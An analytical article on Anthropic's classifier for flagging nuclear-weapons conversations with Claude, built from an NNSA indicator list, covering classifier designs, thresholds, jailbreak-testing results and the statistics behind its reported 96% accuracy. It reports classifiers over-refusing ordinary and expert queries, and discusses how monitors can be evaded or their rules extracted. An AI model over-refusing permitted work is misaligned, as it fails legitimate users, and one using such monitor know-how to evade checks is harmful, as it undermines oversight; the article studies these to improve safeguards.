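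Specific indicators have another drawback. In the examination example, the instruction about the wrong year would not catch a candidate who cheated by another method, whereas an invigilator looking for odd behaviour might. Similarly, a classifier built only on exact details could miss a dangerous conversation that approached the subject in an unexpected way. A specific list gives fewer false alarms, but it finds more of the real cases only if the people who wrote it anticipated them.

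The board could reduce the conflict by telling the invigilators to compare scripts from the same room and report any that share the same unusual mistakes. This instruction is precise but reveals nothing about the questions. The equivalent for NNSA would be an indicator that states no facts about weapons and describes a pattern in the conversation, such as a user who keeps returning to the same restricted subject after Claude has declined to help. Nobody outside the project knows how much of the list consists of such indicators. Favaro's mention of technical details suggests that at least some of it is about subject matter.

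### A list the government did publish

The U.S. Department of Energy has faced the same choice before and published the result, *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018), a handbook for officials who review old classified documents before release. Most of these officials work in other agencies and are not nuclear specialists. The handbook lists subjects and terms that may point to nuclear secrets, but warns that it won't help them determine what is classified. When they notice a possible problem, they send the document to the department, where someone qualified decides.

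The department chose broad terms and relied on context to narrow them. One of its examples is an everyday word that calls for a referral in a passage about making uranium but not in one about guarding a building. Reviewers who are unsure of the context should refer the document rather than guess.

The department openly accepts that this approach produces many false alarms. It tells reviewers that it would prefer a hundred needless referrals to the release of one document containing nuclear secrets, and that nobody will be penalised for referring too much. A needless referral does little harm because it only delays the release of a file. An AI company that adopted the same ratio would flag a hundred innocent people's conversations for every real case. Anthropic could accept that only if its reviewers cleared those conversations quickly and the users suffered no harm in the meantime.

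The department was willing to publish broad terms in its handbook, so broad terms alone don't seem to need control. NNSA may have controlled the newer, unpublished list because it is more detailed or combines terms in revealing ways. It may also have wanted to stop people from using the list to avoid detection, which would be a reason to control any list of warning signs, including the examination board's. The published facts don't show which reason mattered most.

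### What each side kept back

Anthropic could read the entries on the list, but NNSA could not explain an entry if the explanation was secret. Access to Restricted Data at the Secret level normally requires a Department of Energy "Q" clearance, which involves a full background investigation. Anthropic has not said whether anyone on the project held one. Even if a few people did, they could not have shared the secret explanations with uncleared colleagues or built them into software running on ordinary commercial servers.

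NNSA's staff also work under a "no comment" rule. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the technical accuracy of information in the open literature that they know or suspect to be secret, because an insider's comment can do more damage than the publication itself. The rule was not written for chatbots, and an answer from Claude may not count as open literature, but the same reasoning applies. If Anthropic found a worrying conversation and asked NNSA whether its technical claims were correct, either answer would give the company information about weapons that it should not have.

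To protect its users' privacy, Anthropic did not share their conversations with NNSA. It may also have had legal reasons, because federal law limits when companies that store people's communications may voluntarily give the contents to the government. It isn't settled how far that law covers conversations with a chatbot. The project would have been much more contentious if a weapons agency had routinely read the public's questions to an AI system instead of supplying a list.

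As a result, NNSA could not use real conversations to check whether the classifier was applying the indicators sensibly, and Anthropic could not check the indicators against the classified material. The results they examined together came from synthetic test prompts.

These restrictions made omissions from the list harder to find than entries that are too broad. An entry that is too broad will cause the classifier to keep flagging harmless conversations, and Anthropic's reviewers can discover the mistake by reading them. If NNSA left out an important subject, the classifier will not flag conversations about it, so Anthropic will have nothing to review. Only someone with NNSA's knowledge could notice the omission, and NNSA's staff do not see the traffic.

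### Who can check the list

Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists warned in the same WIRED report that keeping such work classified requires people to put a lot of trust in those who decide what goes into the tools. He was talking about the project as a whole, but his warning applies especially to omissions from the list, since Anthropic cannot find them by itself.

NNSA could also be tempted to include subjects that embarrass it, such as accidents at its own sites. The department's rules forbid officials to classify information in order to hide violations of the law, inefficiency or embarrassment, or to withhold information that is purely about public or worker health and safety. But those rules govern secrecy, not the choice of warning signs for a company's monitoring system. Anthropic's staff are probably better protection, because they can read the entries. Since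 the company joined the project voluntarily, it could refuse to use one that had nothing to do with weapons. There is no sign that NNSA proposed such an entry.

The usual argument for accepting this arrangement is that nobody else could have written the list. Favaro told Axios in 2024 that the federal government has "unique expertise" for testing AI systems against certain national security risks, and Wendin Smith said that NNSA was "uniquely situated" to help. Both were promoting their own partnership, but the argument has a sound legal basis. A university group could assemble a list from the open literature, but it would probably include false leads and miss real ones, because it would not know which published claims about weapons are true and officials who do know could not tell the group. If the group did produce an accurate and specific list, it might have created Restricted Data. The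 government could then classify the list, as it did with John Aristotle Phillips's bomb design, so the group could hardly publish it.

The argument is much weaker for a general list. The department's public handbook and its published presumptions about open and secret subjects would give outside experts a good start, and a broad list might catch many of the conversations that matter. Not every entry is likely to be a grave secret. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace writes that the Manhattan Project's scientists already understood that keeping any single secret would not stop the bomb from spreading. A leaked list is therefore less likely to be a disaster, though weapon design details are still worth protecting.

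The Federation's publication summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. They mostly discussed AI in military nuclear systems and didn't assess Anthropic's classifier. Several participants argued that the government cannot manage AI through "centralized secrecy", because private companies build most of the leading systems. They also thought that AI developers and nuclear specialists often fail to understand each other's work. The Federation suggested permanent, trusted channels between the government, AI companies, the national laboratories and outside experts, including joint red teaming. NNSA's list is an early example of information shared through such a channel, but as far as the public record shows, no outside expert took part.

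The list could be checked independently without being published. A small group of people with clearances but no stake in the project could compare the list with the classified knowledge behind it, then state publicly whether it has serious gaps and whether any entries go beyond weapons. The group could include retired weapons scientists or auditors from the Government Accountability Office, which reviews NNSA's programmes for Congress. The public would still have to trust these reviewers, but would no longer rely only on the agency that wrote the list and the company that uses it. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has announced such a review.

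## Turning the list into a working classifier

Once Anthropic had NNSA's list of risk indicators, it had to turn the list into software that could label conversations. The company has published the order in which it did the work, but very little about the software itself.

### The published steps

Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams built the first version. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), published nine days before the nuclear announcement, describes the Safeguards team as experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. It doesn't mention nuclear specialists, which helps explain why Anthropic still needed NNSA after the list was finished.

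According to Anthropic, NNSA checked that the classifier's scores on the synthetic prompts matched the expected labels. The company refined the classifier and repeated the cycle "to improve precision".

It isn't clear how much expert judgement NNSA's check involved. If every prompt already had an agreed label, Anthropic could have compared the scores with the labels on its own. NNSA would have added much more if its staff also checked the labels, because a question that looks innocent to a software engineer may not look innocent to a weapons designer. FedScoop reported that the agency confirmed whether the classifier's evaluations were correct, which is closer to checking the labels. Anthropic wrote only that it shared results, so NNSA may have been able to tell that the classifier had mislabeled a prompt but not why.

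"Refined" could mean that Anthropic reworded the rules, changed the examples the classifier learned from, or moved the score at which it flags a conversation. "Precision" has a technical meaning, the share of flagged conversations that are truly concerning. If Anthropic meant it that way, the early versions were probably flagging too many harmless prompts, but the same post also uses the word loosely, so this is weak evidence. Anthropic did not say how many rounds there were.

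### What Anthropic has not disclosed

Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the shorter of the two announcements, refers readers to the longer post for "full details". The longer post omits what kind of model the classifier is, how it received the list, which side of a conversation it reads, and what score triggers a flag.

The classifier is probably a version of Claude. In *Building safeguards for Claude*, Anthropic wrote that its detection systems run on "prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models". A prompted model receives the rules as written instructions each time it runs. A fine-tuned model has had further training on examples. The phrase doesn't show which method the nuclear project used.

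Anthropic's post mentions the synthetic prompts only as a way to validate the classifier, and FedScoop gives them the same purpose. Axios reported that Anthropic used them "to train and test" the classifier, but its account is less reliable on this point because it seems to confuse the prompts with NNSA's list, referring to "that list of synthetic prompts". Three hundred prompts would also be very few for training a classifier, which usually takes thousands of examples. Anthropic may have generated a larger training set that it didn't mention, or put a few prompts into the model's instructions as worked examples, which a reporter could reasonably call training.

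Anthropic's wording also varies on what the classifier reads. In the longer post, Anthropic says that it identifies both "queries", which are what users type, and "conversations". The caption to the results refers to "synthetic exchanges", which suggests that the test items included replies. A classifier that reads only the user's messages can detect what someone is after even if Claude refuses to help, while one that reads only Claude's answers can detect whether dangerous information got out but may miss a failed attempt. The references to conversations and exchanges make it more likely that the nuclear classifier reads both sides.

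The phrase "classifier scores" in the post suggests that the system produces a number and that someone chose a cut-off for flagging conversations, but it could also be a casual way of referring to yes-or-no labels.

### A model that reads the rules

Developers usually build a classifier from written rules in one of two ways. The first is to give the rules to a capable language model and ask it to judge each conversation against them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two freely downloadable models made for this job. The developer supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a judgement and its reasoning.

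The main advantage is that the rules are easy to change. If NNSA added an indicator, Anthropic's staff could edit the text, and the new version would apply from the next conversation. OpenAI recommends the approach when a risk is changing quickly, when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or when the developer has too few examples to train one. All three conditions apply fairly well to a nuclear monitor, particularly the last, because real conversations with would-be bomb makers are rare.

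The method can be slow and use a lot of computing. OpenAI says this kind of safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of its computing in some recent launches. Much of that goes to having the model write out its reasoning. Having it answer with a single word is much quicker but loses some of the care that justified using a large model. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a model reasoning directly from the policy.

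A rule-reading model also receives the full text of the rules every time it runs, and its written reasoning may repeat parts of them. OpenAI warns on its *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page that the raw reasoning is for developers and safety staff and should not be shown to general users. OpenAI also tested whether a user's message could get a model to reveal its hidden instructions word for word. On its scale, where 1 is best, the larger model scored 0.993 and the smaller one 0.867. Those tests used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against. Users can't extract the rules this way from a monitor that never replies to them, so for a nuclear list the bigger worry would be the company's own logs and how many employees can read them.

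### A model trained on examples

The other way is to collect correctly labeled conversations and train a model to reproduce the labels. The model has to infer the rules from what the concerning examples have in common and how they differ from the benign ones. A trained classifier can be small, so it takes little compute to run and is fast enough to check an answer while another model is still writing it.

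Changing the rules takes more work, because the developer has to produce new examples and train the model again. OpenAI describes the traditional method as picking out thousands of examples by hand. A developer that has a language model write the examples from the rules can make such changes much faster.

The finished classifier doesn't contain the text of the rules, so leaking it would reveal less than leaking the instructions given to a model that reads the rules. But the system that generates the training examples still contains the rules, and the examples illustrate them in concrete form. To make realistic concerning examples from a specific list, a company might have to generate text about weapons that the Department of Energy would regard as Restricted Data. It would then need to protect the training set more carefully than the list.

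Anthropic seems to treat the detailed rules behind its classifiers as sensitive. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic's account of testing by the American and British governments' AI institutes, lists "granular content policy information" and direct access to classifier scores among the things the company gave trusted government testers. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) omits information that could help people who pose a threat.

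Developers often combine the two methods. OpenAI uses small trained classifiers to pick out conversations on a sensitive subject, such as biology, and has a rule-reading model judge only those. The expensive model doesn't have to process the great majority of traffic, but it can't catch relevant conversations that the small classifiers miss.

### Constitutional Classifiers, a documented relative

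Anthropic has published one classifier design in detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on examples that another model had written from a set of rules. The paper came from Anthropic's safeguards research team in January 2025, a few months before work on the nuclear classifier seems to have started. It shows what the company knew how to do at the time, but nobody has said that the nuclear classifier works the same way.

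The authors called their rules a constitution. It has a harmful half and a harmless half, both in plain English. In the chemical weapons version, the harmful half covers topics such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless half covers many everyday subjects, such as school chemistry, cooking and household cleaners. The paper prints this constitution in full, which was probably safe because its entries are broad categories. NNSA's list, by contrast, apparently includes technical details.

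Building the classifier took several steps:

- A helpful-only model wrote questions covering every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
- The authors multiplied the examples by translating and rewording them, so that the classifier would learn the subject rather than particular phrases.
- They added a pool of ordinary harmless text from outside contractors, and used no customer conversations.
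- They fine-tuned one model to judge the user's message and another to judge Claude's answer as it appeared, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so that the system could stop an answer partway through.

Classifiers trained without the examples based on the harmless half of the rules caught far fewer attacks at the same rate of false alarms. A classifier that has seen only forbidden material is poor at identifying where the forbidden area ends. If NNSA's list contains only warning signs, Anthropic's staff would have had to write the harmless side themselves, which they could do without secret information.

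An early version was very hard to defeat but useless as a product, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude without the classifiers. It needed 23.7% more computation and refused about 19 more conversations (0.38%) in a random sample of 5,000. Sharma and colleagues also compared it with three variants of a setup in which a larger Claude model received the rules as instructions. The trained classifiers, built on a smaller model, stopped more attacks, refused fewer ordinary conversations and used less computation than any of the three.

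The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of real user questions about chemistry, roughly nine times the general figure. They wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very hard chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set. The researchers attributed the gap to the classifiers' limited understanding of advanced chemistry and found that larger classifiers generally did better. A nuclear classifier could easily have the same weakness, with its mistakes concentrated among reactor engineers and physicists, and a rate averaged over all users would hide it.

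The January 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), aimed to reduce computing costs. It replaced the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the question that prompted it. The new classifier's rules cover nuclear weapons as well as chemical, biological and radiological ones. Paid testers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as with the older design, but computation rose by 50%.

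A cascade reduced the computation by screening every exchange with a simple check and passing only suspicious ones to a better classifier that needs more computation. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the numbers Claude computes internally while writing into a score. Claude computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, and the system then combined the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. It used about a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious weakness.

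Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post for general readers, reports that the refusal rate fell 87% from the original 0.38%. That comparison is generous, because Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design again, with rules for all four kinds of weapon, and found a refusal rate of 0.073%, which makes the like-for-like fall about a third. Their exchange classifier refused less than the final system, at 0.038%. The saving in computation is more impressive, and more relevant to a nuclear monitor that covers only a percentage of traffic. If that limit exists to save computation, a probe would do much to remove it, though Anthropic has not said that this is the reason.

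### Where to set the threshold

Classifiers of this kind usually give each conversation a score, often between 0 and 1, and flag those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Five invented conversations illustrate this choice.

| Conversation | True label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A student asks how a reactor's output stays steady | Benign | 0.05 |
| A nurse asks how long a radioactive medicine lasts | Benign | 0.15 |
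| A user who wants a weapon asks an unclear question | Concerning | 0.50 |
| A novelist asks for realistic detail about a 1940s bomb project | Benign | 0.60 |
| A user asks outright for a weapon design | Concerning | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the classifier flags the last three conversations. It catches both concerning ones, so the detection rate is 100%, but it also flags the novelist, so the false positive rate is one in three. With a threshold of 0.7, it flags only the outright request. This avoids the false positive but misses the unclear question, so the detection rate falls to 50%. A threshold of 0.55 is worse than either, because the classifier flags the novelist and still misses the unclear question.

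No threshold classifies all five correctly, since the novelist scores higher than one of the people who want a weapon. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other. To remove both, the developer has to improve the scores with better rules, better examples or a more capable model.

Whether to prefer false alarms or misses depends on what happens after a flag. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, since a false alarm at that stage only triggers a second check. The complete system refuses 0.05%, about a hundred times less, because a refusal reaches the user. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on similar work at Google, combines a probe with a rule-reading model that needs more compute, and sends that model only the conversations the probe scores between two thresholds. The developer controls the extra compute by widening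 or narrowing the band between them. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 in the example, the rule-reading model would judge two conversations instead of five, the novelist and the unclear question. If it judged both correctly, the system would make no mistakes.

Developers usually set a classifier's threshold by deciding how many false positives they can tolerate and then catching as much as possible within that limit. Sharma and colleagues allowed their classifiers at most half a percentage point of extra false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT, and up to 5% on single questions. They then picked the thresholds that stopped the most attacks within those limits.

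Anthropic published one detection rate and one false positive rate for the nuclear classifier, both measured at a single, unstated threshold. If it had published both rates at several thresholds, outsiders could have seen whether the classifier separates concerning from benign conversations well at all of them or only at a carefully chosen one. Anthropic could have done this without revealing any prompts or indicators.

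## What the reported 96 percent accuracy shows

Anthropic's short announcement gives one measure of the classifier's performance, "96% accuracy in preliminary testing". According to the longer post, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct.

The figures come from the synthetic test that NNSA checked, which used more than 300 prompts. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that the company generated the prompts, instead of taking them from users, to protect privacy.

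The classifier labeled 5.2% of the harmful conversations benign. Axios first reported that it had labeled 5.2% of the benign conversations harmful, then corrected its story. That error rate would have meant 5,200 false flags in every 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. The corrected figure means that the classifier misses about one in twenty of the people who really want a weapon, and there are very few of them.

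According to the extract in Briefly's *Anthropic scanning Claude chats for DIY nuke queries*, The Register used the same figure to say that "no more than five percent" of requests for help with building a bomb should go undetected. The Register was partly joking, but it treated the result of one small test as an upper limit on the classifier's errors in use.

### How many prompts of each kind

The published percentages imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. The classifier mislabeled no benign prompts, so every error was a missed concerning prompt. These errors made up 3.8% of all prompts (100 minus 96.2) and 5.2% of the concerning ones (100 minus 94.8), so the concerning share was 3.8/5.2.

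The counts must also be whole numbers, which narrows the possibilities. Twelve misses would give both percentages in a set with 229 to 233 concerning prompts and 312 to about 320 prompts in all. A set of 230 concerning and 85 benign prompts fits well. Eleven misses would require fewer than 300 prompts, which conflicts with FedScoop's figure. Thirteen would require about 340, which a spokesperson might still call "more than 300", so twelve is only the best guess.

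| Inferred counts | Labeled concerning | Labeled benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts | 218 | 12 | 230 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |

These counts are inferred from rounded percentages and assume that FedScoop's total and Anthropic's percentages describe the same round of testing, which is likely but not certain.

Accuracy depends heavily on the mixture of concerning and benign prompts. A program that labeled every prompt concerning would score 73% on this set. Anthropic's classifier, with the same two error rates, would score 97.4% on a set split evenly between the two kinds. If one conversation in 10,000 were concerning, the classifier would score over 99.99%, but a program that labeled everything benign would score 99.99% without detecting any concerning conversations. The detection rate and false positive rate don't depend on the mixture in this way, so they are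 more useful for judging the classifier.

### How far chance could have moved the results

Both rates come from small samples, so they depend partly on luck. The classifier missed 12 of 230 prompts, but it might miss more or fewer in another 230 like them. The 95% range, which is roughly the set of true miss rates that would fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 3% to 9%. The true detection rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere between about 91% and 97%.

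The classifier flagged none of the 85 benign prompts, but its true false positive rate could still be above zero. If the true rate were 1%, the classifier would label all 85 correctly about 43% of the time (0.99 to the 85th power). At a true rate of 2%, this would happen about 18% of the time, and at 3.5%, about 5% of the time. Statisticians conventionally use 5% as the cutoff, so 3.5% is about the highest rate consistent with the result.

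A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. If something has not happened in n independent tries, the upper end of the 95% range is about 3/n, which is 3.5% for 85 tries. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions" as concerning. A test of 85 prompts can rule out a classifier that flags one harmless conversation in ten, but not one that flags one in fifty. Anthropic reported in the same post that the classifier flagged some harmless conversations in real traffic.

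The absence of false positives may also be partly due to the choice of threshold. A developer who chooses the threshold after seeing the scores can set it just above the highest-scoring benign prompt. The test will then show no false positives however good or bad the classifier is, and any errors will be missed concerning prompts. This procedure would produce the kind of result reported, with no false positives and a dozen misses.

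If the threshold was set at the highest score among the 85 benign prompts, a new benign conversation of the same kind would have a 1 in 86 chance, or about 1.2%, of scoring above it, because each of the 86 is equally likely to have the highest score. Anthropic has not said how it set the threshold, and it may have fixed it beforehand. But a false positive rate of around 1% is a reasonable starting assumption for estimating how the classifier would perform on real traffic.

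### What happens when concerning conversations are rare

Suppose users hold 100,000 conversations with Claude on nuclear subjects, and 10 of them are concerning. These numbers are hypothetical. Anthropic has not published a base rate and has said only that nuclear conversations are "rare but high-stakes".

At a detection rate of 94.8%, the classifier would catch nine or ten of the 10 concerning conversations. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would also flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 1,009 flagged conversations, about nine, would be concerning.

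| False positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Concerning conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 3,500 | 9 or 10 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 or 10 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 or 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 or 10 | 49% |
| 0% | 0 | 9 or 10 | 100% |

A clean result on 85 benign prompts is compatible with every row of this table.

The general formula needs three quantities: the detection rate D, the false positive rate F and the base rate B.

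Precision = (D × B) / (D × B + F × (1 − B))

The first term, D × B, is the share of all traffic that is concerning and flagged, and F × (1 − B) is the share that is harmless and flagged. When B is tiny, the second term is much larger than the first unless F is tiny too. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a flag by the test's accuracy and forget how rare the target is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models for unethical conduct, addresses this by reporting precision at a base rate chosen to resemble real use.

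*Unknown Unknowns* (2026) provides a measured example. It tested whether language models acting as judges could detect hidden intentions in other models' output. On one category of hidden intention, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 caught 99% of the real cases with a precision of 0.82 when half the test items were real cases. When only 5% of the items were real cases, precision fell sharply, to about 0.19 by the formula above, so roughly four flags in five would be wrong. That 5% base rate is still 500 times the one in the nuclear example.

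At a false positive rate of 3.5%, the classifier would have wrongly flagged three prompts in Anthropic's test set and correctly flagged 218, so nearly 99% of its flags would have been right. At the same rate on the hypothetical traffic, only 0.3% would be right. The share drops because the test set had nearly three concerning prompts for every benign one, while the traffic has almost 10,000 harmless conversations for every concerning one. High accuracy on the test set therefore gives very little information about how many live flags would be right.

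The detection rate hardly affects precision, because a classifier that missed 9% of concerning conversations would catch 9.1 of every 10 on average, and one that missed 3% would catch 9.7. Precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, which Anthropic measured with only about a quarter of its prompts.

The base rate in the example could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. With a false positive rate of 1%, about 9% of flags would be correct if 100 in 100,000 conversations were concerning, and about 0.1% if only one were. If the classifier also runs on conversations unrelated to nuclear subjects, those could add some false flags, though they should be much easier to label.

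The classifier could still be useful with low precision. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would reduce 100,000 conversations to about 1,000, and a flagged conversation would be over 90 times as likely to be concerning as one picked at random. At a rate of 3.5%, it would be about 27 times as likely. How useful this is depends on what Anthropic does with the flags. In a cascade like the one Anthropic built for its newer classifiers, a second check that cleared 99 of every 100 wrong flags would leave 10 wrong flags and the nine right ones. If employees had to read all 1,000 conversations instead, the review would take much more staff time and intrude much more on users' privacy.

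### What else limits the test

The calculations so far assume that real conversations resemble the test prompts, but Anthropic found actual traffic "more complex and surprising" than its synthetic data, which provided "clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges". A student who asks how a reactor works and a person who asks outright for a bomb design are both easy to classify. Errors are more likely with a reactor physicist whose ordinary work overlaps with weapons physics, or a person who hides bad intentions.

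The difficulty of the benign prompts can greatly change the false positive rate. At the rates Sharma and colleagues reported, Anthropic's chemical weapons classifier would wrongly flag about one of 85 easier chemistry questions, but 22 of 85 very hard ones. Anthropic has not said how many of the benign nuclear prompts, if any, were at the level of a working specialist.

How prompts are written also matters. *NodeSyn* (2026) compared three sets of test queries about self-harm: one written by people, one of ordinary synthetic queries, and one generated by a more elaborate method. Three independent safety classifiers all flagged significantly more model answers to the elaborate set. The study counted flagged answers, not the classifiers' mistakes, and self-harm is a very different subject from nuclear risk. Still, it suggests that the same safety tools could give quite different results depending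 on whether a developer generates simple or complicated prompts.

Anthropic generated its 300 prompts from NNSA's examples, so the prompts may not be 300 independent pieces of evidence. The 85 benign prompts could, for instance, be five variations on each of 17 examples. If the classifier treated all the variations on an example alike, the test would contain only 17 independent trials, and the upper limit on the false positive rate would rise from 3.5% to more than 15%. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has said how many examples there were or how closely the prompts followed them.

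An average can also hide a gap in the classifier's coverage. The 12 misses might have been scattered over many subjects, which would suggest ordinary noise, or concentrated in one. If NNSA's list had 20 entries and Anthropic wrote about the same number of prompts for each, there would be 11 or 12 prompts per entry, so a dozen misses could mean that the classifier failed to recognise one kind of warning sign altogether. That would be much more serious than scattered misses, even though the detection rate would be the same. NNSA might have been able to tell which had happened from the results it received.

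Anthropic refined the classifier after NNSA's feedback and tested it again. This is a sensible way to build a classifier, but it can overstate accuracy if the same prompts are reused, because the developer will have fixed some mistakes that occur in those prompts but rarely elsewhere. The usual remedy is to hold back a separate set of prompts and use it only once, at the end. Anthropic may have done this, or it may have generated new prompts each time it repeated what it calls "the cycle", but it does not say that the published figures come from prompts it had not used before.

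Anthropic also produced the test prompts and their labels, apart from the examples NNSA supplied and whatever NNSA corrected in its check. When a developer asks a language model to write a concerning prompt, the request usually determines the label. If the generator and the classifier were both versions of Claude, which is plausible but unconfirmed, they may have learned similar patterns for what a dangerous question looks like. The classifier would then do well on the test partly because it was recognising the style of a related model. NNSA's check would catch some wrong labels, but it could not add kinds of question that nobody had thought to generate. Wrong labels might also have made the classifier look worse than it is, if some of the 12 missed prompts were actually harmless.

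Anthropic has not published the test prompts, probably because they would reveal something about NNSA's controlled list, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's other weapons filters. Anthropic's support page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* warns that the model's filters, which cover nuclear and other weapons, may wrongly flag legitimate queries. These filters can block a message and may work quite differently from the nuclear classifier. But if Anthropic has not eliminated false positives there, a true false-positive rate of exactly zero for the nuclear classifier is hard to believe.

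### In defence of the test

Anthropic called the testing preliminary in both posts. It also published the detection rate and the false positive rate separately and admitted that its examples were clear-cut. Most of the criticisms above depend on what it disclosed.

There is also a good reason for the lopsided mixture. A random sample of 315 conversations from the hypothetical traffic would have had only about a 3% chance of including a concerning one. A developer needs concerning examples to measure a detection rate, and when real ones are that rare it has to make them. But Anthropic used the same small set to measure false positives, which takes many more benign examples.

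Anthropic and NNSA could not check the classifier together on real conversations because of limits on what each could share. For a first project under those limits, a synthetic test was a practical way to find out whether Anthropic's software applied NNSA's list roughly as NNSA intended. The result is evidence that it did, because 300 prompts would have been plenty to expose a classifier that badly misapplied the list or flagged anything that mentioned uranium.

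This defence is sound for the test as a step in development, but it doesn't support some of the conclusions Anthropic drew from the test. The company wrote that the classifier "appears to strike the right balance" between too much caution and too little. That balance depends on the false positive rate among real students and specialists, but the test used easy examples and only narrowed the rate on those to between zero and about 3.5%.

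### A stronger test within the same limits

NNSA and Anthropic could measure the detection and false positive rates separately, since NNSA has the knowledge needed to test detection and Anthropic has the ordinary conversations needed to test for false positives.

To test the detection rate, weapons specialists who did not help write the list could write new concerning prompts, including unclear ones. Two of them could label each prompt independently, and their disagreements would show how much of the subject is a matter of opinion. NNSA could then run a copy of the classifier on its own secure systems, much as its staff tested Claude, and return only the number of prompts caught and missed. Anthropic would never read the prompts, so they could contain classified details and Anthropic could not tune the classifier to them. With 1,000 concerning prompts and the same miss rate, the 95% range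 for that rate would narrow from 3–9% to about 4–7%.

NNSA could also tell Anthropic whether the misses were concentrated in one subject. If the answer was sensitive, NNSA could revise the list instead of explaining the problem.

To measure false positives, Anthropic would need a large set of harmless conversations and a fixed version of the classifier. It could pay reactor engineers, radiographers and historians to hold realistic conversations about their work, and add nuclear-related exchanges from public collections. No user's private data would go to NNSA. By the rule of three, 3,000 harmless conversations with no wrong flags would lower the upper limit on the false positive rate to 0.1%, and 30,000 would lower it to 0.01%. Anthropic should report the rate for specialists separately, because a low average could hide a high rate among them.

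Anthropic's staff can check precision on real traffic by reviewing a sample of the flagged conversations and counting how many are concerning. Real traffic is far less useful for finding misses, because in the hypothetical traffic reviewers would have to read about 190,000 unflagged conversations, on average, to find one that the classifier should have caught. Test prompts written by NNSA would remain the practical way to measure detection.

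Software could reduce the amount of private conversation that people have to read. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a second model to predict when a safety filter has made a mistake, and tests it on kinds of data left out of the training. In the version that gave a language model worked examples, the second model was 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate at judging whether the filter was right than a baseline that always trusted the filter. The improvement generally shrank as the filter became more accurate, so a nuclear classifier with a very low error rate may benefit least.

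One test would not be enough, because the mixture of conversations changes. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they are confident enough, and warns that its guarantees hold only for the mixture of requests on which the researchers certified a system. When the researchers raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30% without updating the system, precision fell to 0.753. Correcting for the new mixture restored precision to 0.935, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests.

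A change in what the same question usually means is harder to correct. After a popular film about the atomic bomb, for example, a question that once came mainly from specialists might come mostly from curious viewers. In the *Available Guardrails* experiments, automatic monitoring detected only 11.3% of such changes within 2,000 checks when the correct answers had shifted by 2.5%. Anthropic would therefore need newly labeled conversations at regular intervals, and sooner if an event changed who was asking about nuclear weapons.

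## How the classifier works on real Claude conversations

By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a share of Claude conversations, as an experimental addition to its existing safeguards. Axios described the share as limited. Anthropic has not explained how it chose the conversations, and it does not appear to have announced whether the experiment ended, grew or became permanent.

A user's chance of being flagged depends on how Anthropic samples conversations as well as on the percentage it samples. Suppose the classifier read a random 10% of conversations and caught 94.8% of the concerning ones it read, as in the synthetic test. It would catch about 9.5% of all concerning conversations. If each conversation were sampled independently, a user with 20 concerning conversations would still have about an 86% chance of at least one flag. If Anthropic instead picked 10% of accounts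 at random and ran the classifier on every conversation in them, that user's chance of a flag would be about 10%, however many concerning conversations they had.

The classifier was probably running on real Claude conversations by June 2025. Anthropic wrote that the classifier had wrongly flagged some conversations about "recent events in the Middle East", which fits the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites that month. Joint development probably began that spring, so deployment would have taken only a few months.

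### Monitoring and blocking

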